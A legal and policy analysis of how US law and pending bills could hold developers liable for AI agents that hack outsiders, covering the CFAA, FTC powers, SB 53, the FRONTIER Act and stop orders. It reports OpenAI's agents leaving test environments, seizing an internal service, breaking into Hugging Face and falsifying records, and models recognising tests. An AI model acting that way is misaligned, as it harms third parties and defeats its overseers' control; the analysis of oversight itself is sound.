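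The CFAA doesn't always require that an intruder meant to cause damage. Someone who breaks into a computer on purpose can be guilty of recklessly damaging it, and of a lesser offence even if the damage was an accident. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another across the early internet. It spread much faster than he had expected and crashed machines around the country. Morris said he hadn't meant to damage anything, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use.

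So losing control of a program doesn't excuse someone who wanted it to break in. The billing firm in the hospital example only wanted its invoices matched. OpenAI wanted its agents to hack, but only the targets in the exercise.

Johnson reports that Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to have evidence that the defendant knew, when he acted, the facts that made his access unauthorised. The policy doesn't bind judges, but prosecutors decide which criminal cases reach them. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for these hacks under the present statute.

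A victim who sues under the CFAA has the same problem, because the defendant must have violated the Act. Since 2001 the Act has also barred suits under it for negligent software design. The hospital would therefore have to rely on state law.

The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in California on 29 September, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face violated the state's computer-access statute. LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and isn't asking for damages (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". California's statute covers people who knowingly access a computer, so the case may test whether a company can know what its agents are doing when none of its employees does. The court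 might never reach that question, because OpenAI may argue that LASST has no right to sue since it wasn't the victim.

### Adding up what employees knew

Under federal law, a company can commit a crime only through people. Normally an employee must commit the offence in the course of his work and at least partly for the company's benefit. Even Ohm's imaginary employee might not meet this test, because if he broke into another firm to cheat on his employer's exam, he was hardly acting for his employer's benefit.

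Some courts have treated a company as knowing everything its employees knew between them, even if no single employee knew enough to be guilty. In the 1980s a customer of the Bank of New England repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The bank had a duty to report these withdrawals and didn't. An appeals court accepted the combined-knowledge reasoning and upheld the bank's conviction in 1987.

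Under this approach, OpenAI knew by early July that its agents were exchanging messages, had reached the internet and had seized control of an internal service. But it did not know that agents were inside Hugging Face until a week after the attack had ended. Courts have also been reluctant to infer intent by combining what different people knew when none of them had that intent.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents hacked somebody could say it didn't know they were able to. After several incidents, Kajunju said, the next company is "at a minimum knowing". The date each company learned of its incidents would still matter. Dickinson Wright reports that researchers later linked OpenAI's agents to an attack in May on RubyGems, a registry of software packages. The May attack would help prove what OpenAI knew in July only if somebody at the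 company had made the connection by then.

Kajunju's argument works well for showing that a company knew what its agents could do, but less well for showing that it knew about a particular break-in. Suppose agents break into an outside system in 1% of runs. A company that runs 500 of them has a better than 99% chance of causing at least one break-in, and its managers can calculate this. But a construction company that builds enough towers can be just as sure that someone will eventually fall to their death, and courts ask whether it took an unreasonable risk rather than conclude that it knowingly killed that person.

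### Punishing recklessness

Roughly, a person is reckless if he knows about a substantial and unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports from a discussion on Capitol Hill that some criminal statutes already accept recklessness in place of intent. Recklessness fits the events of 2026 better than intent does. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests within days of finding that agents had taken over one of its services, and a jury could decide whether its managers had understood the danger.

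Congress would have to apply a recklessness standard to the break-in itself, because the CFAA already punishes reckless damage, but only after an intentional break-in. Alternatively, Congress could follow the GUARD Act, a bill on chatbots and minors (text on Bill Sponsor), which would make it an offence to "design, develop, or make available" a chatbot while knowing about, or recklessly disregarding, certain dangers to minors. A court would then examine the state of mind of the people who built the chatbot and would not have to decide whether the chatbot had intentions.

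The drawback is that recklessness depends on what a company knew. A developer that tests its agents thoroughly and writes down the results creates evidence against itself, while one that never looks may only have been careless. (Courts do treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if the defendant strongly suspected the truth and took steps to avoid confirming it.)

A developer could also argue that the risk it took was justified. Tests like OpenAI's measure how well models can hack, and safeguards are hard to design against an ability nobody has measured. The jury would then have to decide how secure the test environment should have been. Participants in the Capitol Hill discussion warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful.

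### An offence of leaving agents unsupervised

Congress could instead make it a crime to run a powerful agent without adequate supervision, regardless of intent. American food law already works similarly. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a national supermarket chain, who had been fined $250 after inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that he intended the violation, only that he had the authority to prevent the problem and hadn't done so.

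Courts accept offences that don't require a guilty mind partly because the penalties are small. When a crime carries years in prison, judges usually assume that Congress meant to require a guilty mind unless the statute clearly says otherwise. A $250 fine wouldn't trouble a frontier developer, although a conviction might embarrass its chief executive.

Supervision would also be difficult to define. People buy agents so that they don't have to watch them, and METR's Chris Painter told the same hearing that agents often act too fast for humans to follow in detail. Requiring a person to approve every step would forbid most of what agents are for. If the law accepted automated monitoring instead, somebody would have to decide how good the monitor must be. Bailey doubts that changing the CFAA to cover these hacks would necessarily help, because such laws are supposed to be "technology neutral".

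Ohm's own proposals mostly concern civil liability. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he suggested amending the CFAA so that people could sue developers and deployers for their losses when an agent commits a cyberattack. He would also make both strictly liable for serious injuries and deaths, and Liu reports that this strict liability would extend to damage to critical infrastructure.

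Ohm told senators that companies could already be held accountable in civil courts under state tort law and consumer protection law, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But he expects "a lot of confusing case law" before the courts settle how those laws apply.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill and the CLAIM Act

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Hawley and Murphy announced the day after the hearing, draws on several of these ideas. It would apply parts of the CFAA to operators that knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes computer hacking damage or loss", in MeriTalk's summary. This leaves some doubt about whether the agent or the operator must be reckless. If a court may call the agent's behaviour reckless by comparing it with what a careful person would have done, the billing firm is liable because it knowingly ran the agent.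 If the firm itself must have been reckless, it will probably escape liability unless it had some warning. Hawley seems to intend the second reading, since he wrote, according to MeriTalk, that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way".

Frontier developers routinely test their models for hacking ability, so they could seldom deny having the knowledge the bill requires. Most cases would be about whether their safeguards were reasonable, and would closely resemble the negligent-design suits that the CFAA now rules out.

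The bill would require only that a developer had reason to know, which is a low standard for a crime. Hawley has described the criminal part more narrowly, as covering companies that actually know what their agents can do. The difference would matter to a firm that had never tested its model. Murphy says the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time", so its wording could determine whether an executive who should have known, but didn't, goes to prison.

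The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue operators and developers to block hacking offences. This may be the bill's most useful power, because intent matters less once a court has issued an order. A federal judge can hold a company in civil contempt and fine it until it complies, even if it broke the order by accident.

Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act would also create civil claims against both operators and developers over hacking by agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The draft's test for developers is whether the same conduct would be unlawful for a person, which comes close to making Ohm's comparison a legal rule. But a person who breaks into a computer commits a federal crime only if he does it intentionally. If a court imagined a person who deliberately used the contractor's password,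 the developer would be liable even if nobody there intended the break-in. If it imagined a person who got into the hospital's records by accident, the gap would remain almost as it is. Congress would need to specify whether the imagined person acts intentionally.

Neither bill is likely to become law quickly. Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for AI legislation, but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government. At the September hearing, most of Hawley's fellow Republicans were more worried about falling behind China.

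Contracts are also shifting some of the risk to businesses that use AI. Dickinson Wright reports that a major AI provider's new terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Under such terms, the billing firm might have to bear alone a loss that its provider would otherwise share. But the hospital never signed the contract, so it could still sue the provider, and no contract can transfer criminal guilt.

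### "Unfair or deceptive"

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and the FTC can enforce it without proving intent. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury.

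If a developer advertises that its agent never exceeds its permissions, but has found in its own tests that it sometimes does, the advertisement is deceptive even if the marketing department believed it. The rule against unfair practices could also apply to poor containment. In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computers three times and took payment card details from more than 619,000 customers. The FTC sued Wyndham over its weak security, and an appeals court held in 2015 that such weakness could be an unfair practice, even though Wyndham hadn't wanted anyone to break in. A developer that fails to contain its agents is in a similar position. According to Keith, the former FTC official Aaron Rieke told the Capitol Hill audience that lawyers would go after companies rather than their models.

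The Straits Times reports that Ferguson has suggested the FTC's power to act against companies that fail to disclose data breaches might also apply to AI developers. If so, a developer that discovered its agents had broken into someone else's database and didn't disclose it could be liable, even if it wasn't to blame for the break-in.

His dissent in the Rytr case limits how far he can take this. He argued that an unfair practice requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury, and the FTC later set the order aside because the original case hadn't met Section 5's requirements. An action over the attack on Hugging Face would be consistent with that view, because the break-in happened and the company's own agents carried it out, but an action against a developer merely because its agent could hack would not. The FTC would also have to show that consumers were hurt, which would be easier for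 diverted ambulances than for four stolen code repositories.

News reports confirmed on 30 September that the FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the investigation reportedly covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data and incidents in which agents left their test environments. An investigation isn't an accusation, and the FTC can close one without taking action.

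Zweifel-Keegan adds that the FTC can enforce the promises in the White House accord. The accord is not binding, but a company that publicly promises to monitor its models and then doesn't may be deceiving its customers. The FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to them. It would also struggle to enforce the softer deadlines, since a company that said it "will aim" to do something can usually claim that it tried.

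The weakest part of Section 5 is the penalty. The FTC generally can't fine a company for its first violation. It obtains an order and can seek fines if the company breaks it. In 2019, for example, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 privacy order. The order also has to be specific. In 2018 an appeals court threw out one that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to have reasonable data security, because it didn't specify what the laboratory had to do or stop doing. An order requiring OpenAI to keep its agents under control might fail for the same reason, and to write a more precise one, the FTC would have to know which precautions work. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws and can often seek penalties for a first violation.

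### What Ferguson's position needs

Ferguson says that agents carry out people's instructions and that existing law is enough. If he is right about the instructions, the CFAA has no gap, because a person who tells software to break into a computer intends the break-in, as Morris did. A gap appears only when nobody gave such an instruction, as seems to have happened at Hugging Face. Ferguson then has to rely mostly on consumer law, which has weak penalties for a first offence.

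None of this makes the agents responsible for themselves. OpenAI can be morally responsible for what its agents did even if no federal prosecutor could convict it of hacking. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, also thinks the law has to change before AI companies answer for what their systems do. Hawley, who calls agents products, agrees with Ferguson about whom to blame and wants a new statute for that reason. Someone who thinks AI is only a tool can consistently support his proposal, and may have to if the FTC's investigation ends in an order with no penalty.

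## Statutory duties before harm occurs

A statute can place duties on a developer before its agents have hurt anyone, without requiring proof of what the company intended. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws of this kind since 2024, and Congress is considering others. Some duties only require a company to publish how it plans to address a danger. The strictest rules let an official or a judge overrule a company's decision to release a model.

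### From publishing a plan to stopping a model

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after he vetoed SB 1047, relies mostly on disclosure. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law specifically about frontier AI safety. A large developer must publish a plan for finding and addressing catastrophic risks, and must follow that plan. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The developer chooses its own tests and decides how much risk is acceptable.

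Incident reports give the government information that a company might prefer to keep private. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or gets hurt. OpenAI's agents could therefore spend three days inside Hugging Face's systems without triggering that clause. (Another clause covers models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The agents did falsify some records, so it might have applied.)

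The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has no such injury condition and shortens the deadline to 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. If the bill had been law, the agents' takeover of one of OpenAI's internal services in early July might have triggered this deadline, in which case a report would have been due at about the time OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and the OpenAI leaders responsible for incidents hadn't understood what was happening.

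Employees sometimes understand a danger before their managers do. SB 53 protects staff who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The House draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act also included whistleblower protections, but the bill itself doesn't.

An outside audit gives someone other than the company access to its records. The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own plan. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether its plan and practices are good enough. In California,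 SB 813 proposed state-approved private bodies to certify developers, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors.

The developer chooses and pays the verifier, which might tempt the verifier to be lenient. The bill's main safeguard is that a verifier loses its licence if models it approved turn out to be too dangerous, unless it had found the fault and recommended an adequate fix. Victims of a catastrophe could hardly ever sue the verifier, because they would need clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct had caused a death or serious injury.

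A statutory duty of care goes further, because it governs how the company designs the model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) says Senate negotiators want developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It relays a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and others close to the talks. The duty resembles negligence law, but an agency could enforce it before anyone was hurt if the final text allowed that. No text had appeared when Stan wrote.

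Registration can be quite mild, though it sounds stricter than a duty of care. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer could not build or run a frontier model without filing a yearly statement of its owners and contact details and paying a fee. Nothing in the bill lets an official refuse a complete statement. Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission, which officials can refuse.

A licence also changes who has to produce the evidence. A developer seeking one must show that its model is safe enough, whereas a government that wants to stop a model already in use must show that it is dangerous. A licensing requirement therefore keeps a model off the market when nobody knows much about it, while a rule that makes the government prove danger lets it stay in use.

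### Laws already passed

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Who can stop a model | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety plan, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Nobody under this law | $1 million per violation |
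| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | Roughly the same large developers | Safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours, registration | Nobody under this law | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties presumed to apply above 10^25 operations | Technical documentation, and for the top tier also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | The European Commission, which can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
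| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026 text) | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers by revenue and spending | Reports on new models and incidents, and for larger firms also a safety plan, registration and audits | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying a stop order |

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in 2026 to increase transparency and accountability in the largest AI models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors treat it as closely related to the California and New York laws.

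For a big company, the European penalty is far larger than the American ones. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could owe $300 million under EU rules and $1 million for one violation of SB 53. But the FRONTIER Act's penalties accrue daily, so a company that went a year without its required audit could owe $365 million.

The threshold for the EU's extra duties is also a tenth of the American one, so those duties reach models that no American statute covers. *California SB 53* (2025) states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If a future model like o1-mini proved dangerous but fell below the thresholds, Congress would have to change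 the law to cover it.

In other respects, the bill deals with problems that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised about compute and spending. It counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total. It also adds affiliates' spending together, whether or not a company books it as a current expense. It does not resolve how to divide computing costs between developing models and serving customers.

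### Three ways to order a stop

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) both give that date, although the bill's printed text is dated 22 July. Three days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI had linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, cited the agents' escape as the kind of incident that shouldn't be kept secret.

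Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover training and internal use as well as release, so it could apply to a research model like the one most of the agents at Hugging Face ran on. A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary.

The process would have two stages. First, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem, unless there was no time. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. During this stage, the company could ask for a hearing within Commerce, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, but it could not ask a court to lift the order unless it had a constitutional claim. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and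 the Secretary could renew it only by finding again that the danger existed. The company could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Anyone who wilfully defied an order could face ten years in prison.

Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order under the bill would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models that learned substantially from its outputs. A developer therefore couldn't avoid the order by slightly retraining the model and releasing it under a new name.

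The Senate draft would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators are John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts on testing.

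Anthropic has privately given members of Congress its own draft bill. Under that draft, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). There would have to be a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the leading developers have disclosed did harm on this scale.

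That threshold is high, but the FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers. The two proposals differ more in who first decides whether to stop a model. Suppose a verifier concludes that a model could break out and attack a power grid. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could shut the model down that day and defend the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could keep running until a judge was persuaded by the evidence to stop it. Judges can grant emergency orders within hours, but the government would need to go to court with a persuasive case ready.

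Leaving the first decision to the Secretary is risky. Frontier developers earn back much of a model's cost in its first few months on the market, as Ball has pointed out, so a mistaken order could be very expensive if it stood for 45 days without ordinary court review. A Secretary might also threaten an order to punish a company that had annoyed the president.

The FRONTIER Act tries to limit such abuse by making its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent officials from repeating the June 2026 restrictions on that ground, but they might avoid the rule by giving another reason, such as keeping the technology away from foreign rivals.

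The word "imminent" may also constrain the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a large disaster. A risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away, so a cautious Secretary could stop a model whose agents often attack outsiders in simulations. The developer would argue that Congress meant an emergency, and a judge might well agree.

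None of the three proposals would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, because OpenAI didn't know about it until a week after it ended. A stop order would have helped earlier, when OpenAI was about to restart its tests, but only if somebody had reported the warning signs and an official had understood them. The billing agent in the hospital example would probably stay below every threshold, as it might have under SB 1047.

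### From a federal ceiling to a federal floor

A federal law can displace, or "preempt", state laws on the same matter. Technology companies have wanted this for years. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* that a White House framework of March 2026 asked Congress to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens" and opposed creating a new federal body to write rules for AI in general.

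Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, though states could still have regulated how people use them. A critic told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". In a letter opposing the freeze, 203 state lawmakers warned that technology companies would use it in court to challenge other state laws.

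The FRONTIER Act that followed was narrower in subject but had no expiry date. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets, though a lawyer could argue that SB 53's obligations weren't new because it was already in force. California's whistleblower rules would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers under the federal law.

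On 19 November, after the Democrats had won both houses, Trahan proposed changing the clause to "floor preemption". State laws that protect people more than the federal law would stand, and the federal law would override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She hadn't released the full text by the end of the month. The new version would also expand incident reporting and make companies disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI, Lau and colleagues write. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

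A federal floor is simple to apply when two laws differ only in degree. A federal deadline of 72 hours for incident reports would replace California's 15 days, while a state could keep a 24-hour deadline. The comparison is harder if a state requires fewer audits than Congress but makes companies publish them in full, because someone has to decide whether that protects people more. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide. If the final text doesn't say, judges probably will.

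The trade group CCIA wants one national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports CCIA president Matt Schruers's argument that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. That complaint is reasonable for rules on age checks or chatbots, but it hardly applies to frontier safety laws, whose main duties fall only on very large companies. CCIA also estimates that preempting state AI laws would bring the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly in extra taxes from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers all state AI laws, so it is weak evidence about the few that the FRONTIER Act would displace.

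States can also make the practical argument that they should keep their powers because Congress may pass nothing. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, proposed a frontier AI bill that would require safety plans and incident reports, and it cleared a state House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would block the core of his proposal, whereas a federal law that set only minimum standards would let Utah keep any stricter parts.

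The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in the autumn. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Like the other pending bills, the act will lapse in early January unless it passes first. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so any new version will need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes to override his veto.

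### Does anyone have to be safe enough?

ARI objects that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. This is true of SB 53, since a company that published a weak plan and followed it would comply with the law.

New York nearly prohibited large developers from deploying AI models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The prohibition was in the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum penalty for repeated violations from $30 million to $3 million.

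European law demands more than ARI's sentence suggests. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to reduce the systemic risks they find and to have adequate cybersecurity, but it doesn't define how much reduction is enough. A voluntary code of practice fills in some of the detail. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable, by criteria they largely set themselves.

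The FRONTIER Act sets a standard of adequacy, but a developer could fall short of it without being fined. If a verifier finds that a company's monitoring is too weak and recommends a better system, the company has 14 days to describe what it will do. The verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The company must send this opinion to the government, and the public gets an edited copy of the verifier's original report. The company can be penalized for missing a step or misrepresenting what it has done, but rejecting the advice is not a listed violation. The Secretary could intervene only if the weakness posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce would also set minimum requirements for safety plans, and these could be strict or barely noticeable.

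The standard is lenient because it treats precautions as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, a developer's models have a 0.2% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, an average of $2 billion a year. If the models bring the public $5 billion in benefits a year, the developer meets the standard even if it refuses to install the $500 million monitoring system that would prevent an average of $1 billion in harm. A court might well find that refusal negligent.

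Publication can still have some effect, because outsiders can compare a company's promises with its conduct. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as a high risk for hacking. The group said OpenAI's published plan therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI answered that the plan required these safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It admitted the wording was ambiguous, and no fine appears to have followed.

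The dispute supports both sides. The law prevented OpenAI from dismissing its plan as a statement of intentions, but the company could still defend itself by interpreting a rule it had written. Partly for this reason, ARI wants the government to set standards. It also wants the government to check compliance itself until a trustworthy market in private auditors exists.

Little evidence is available from Europe yet, because the duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025 but the Commission could not fine their providers until August 2026.

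### Who would control the regulator

If a government agency sets the standard, companies have a strong reason to influence the agency. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and usually end up controlling it. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth a great deal to a few companies but cost each customer so little that hardly anyone organises against it. Stigler pointed out that the American airline regulator had not let any new company into the main long-distance market since 1938.

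Some critics worry that today's leading AI companies will help write safety rules that only those companies can meet. Anthropic's draft bill is an obvious example for critics to cite. But the details of a bill matter more than who wrote it. In Stigler's example, airlines benefited because the regulator could refuse new entrants. A rule that applies only above a spending threshold exempts start-ups, and a registration requirement keeps out hardly any companies if the regulator can't refuse to register them. A licence with demanding tests would fit Stigler's theory much better, especially if the tests copied the incumbents' methods.

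Industry influence can also produce rules that are too weak, as the changes to the RAISE Act suggest, so people who worry about regulatory capture can't assume that less regulation means companies have less influence.

Some commentators would give the job of regulating AI companies to a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that most American brokerage firms must join and fund. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them and can expel them, while a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves the rules. An AI version could pay salaries that attract engineers and could revise its rules faster than Congress or a government department. Opponents argue that AI companies could use its legal powers to act as a cartel.

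The difference in membership size weakens the comparison. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so no single firm can easily dominate it. A frontier AI body might have six members, each paying a large share of the body's budget and employing many of the people the body would like to hire. It would need a board made up mostly of outsiders and an agency that could reject its rules. The agency would then need its own experts, which would reduce the public saving that justified a private body.

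The FRONTIER Act instead divides the work between verifiers and a new Under Secretary. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and Congress's auditors would report on their independence every year. But much depends on the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to write three sets of regulations, on safety plans, on verifiers and on which changes to a model or plan count as significant. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists further tasks, from reading incident reports to licensing verifiers and advising on stop orders. The June draft would have given Commerce's existing AI centre $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill contains no such sum, and its fees cover only the cost of registration. An office with few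 staff would have to rely on companies to explain their own models, which is a form of regulatory capture that can happen without lobbying.

### What a passed test proves

Every duty stronger than a duty to publish depends on someone being able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. A failed test can be convincing, because an agent that attacks outsiders in a simulation is capable of doing so and sometimes will. A passed test is much weaker evidence, partly because a few runs can miss rare behavior. In the British tests, GPT-5.6 Sol acted out of bounds in 1 of 35 runs. If that was its true rate, there was about a 75% chance that ten runs would have shown nothing wrong.

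If a model behaves badly with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* clean runs, an examiner can be 95% confident only that *p* is below roughly 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, for example, the examiner still can't rule out a failure rate just under 1%. To show that an agent misbehaves less than once in a million tasks, the examiner would need about three million clean runs, in conditions like those the agent will meet in use.

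The last requirement is the hardest. OpenAI's agents behaved very differently once the company added the instructions and software it uses in its products, so a test result applies only to the setup tested. A model may also recognise a test. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it reported that the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, repeating the same test won't reveal the difference.

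Supporters of statutory duties can reply that the law needn't rely on a single examination. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would look at a company's monitoring, security and management as well as its models. They would have to file a new report within seven days of deciding that new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding. ARI also wants evaluation to continue after release. Continuous checks like these would have had a fair chance of catching OpenAI's message boards, which the company's own alarm had already detected.

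A failed test can justify a stop order, but a licence requires evidence of safety, so the weakness of passed tests as evidence of safety matters more for licences. If a regulator licensed models on thin evidence, the public might trust them too much. Requiring stronger evidence, which nobody yet knows how to produce, would mean refusing every sufficiently capable model, and the licence would work as a ban.

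## Legal limits on what may be built

Several American lawmakers would explicitly ban some systems instead of requiring a licence that nobody could get. Sanders and Casar would forbid models with certain abilities, and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, would forbid models that can improve themselves. Ted Lieu would let companies build any system they can switch off. MIRI, the institute behind the call for a worldwide halt, has drafted a treaty that would limit computing power in every country that joins.

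### What each proposal would forbid

Stan reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines the superintelligence it would ban as a system that meets either of two conditions. The system either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or could work out how to destroy or disempower humanity and then do so.

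The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, which would have far more effect in the first years. The pause covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that many to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

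Because the end of the pause is tied to staffing, a president who neglected the department would prolong the pause, while one who wanted it over would have a reason to fill the department quickly with people who favoured lenient rules. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump told the United Nations "we will only encourage superintelligence".

The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the prison terms would apply to reckless violations by certain company decision-makers and by individuals acting alone. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation.

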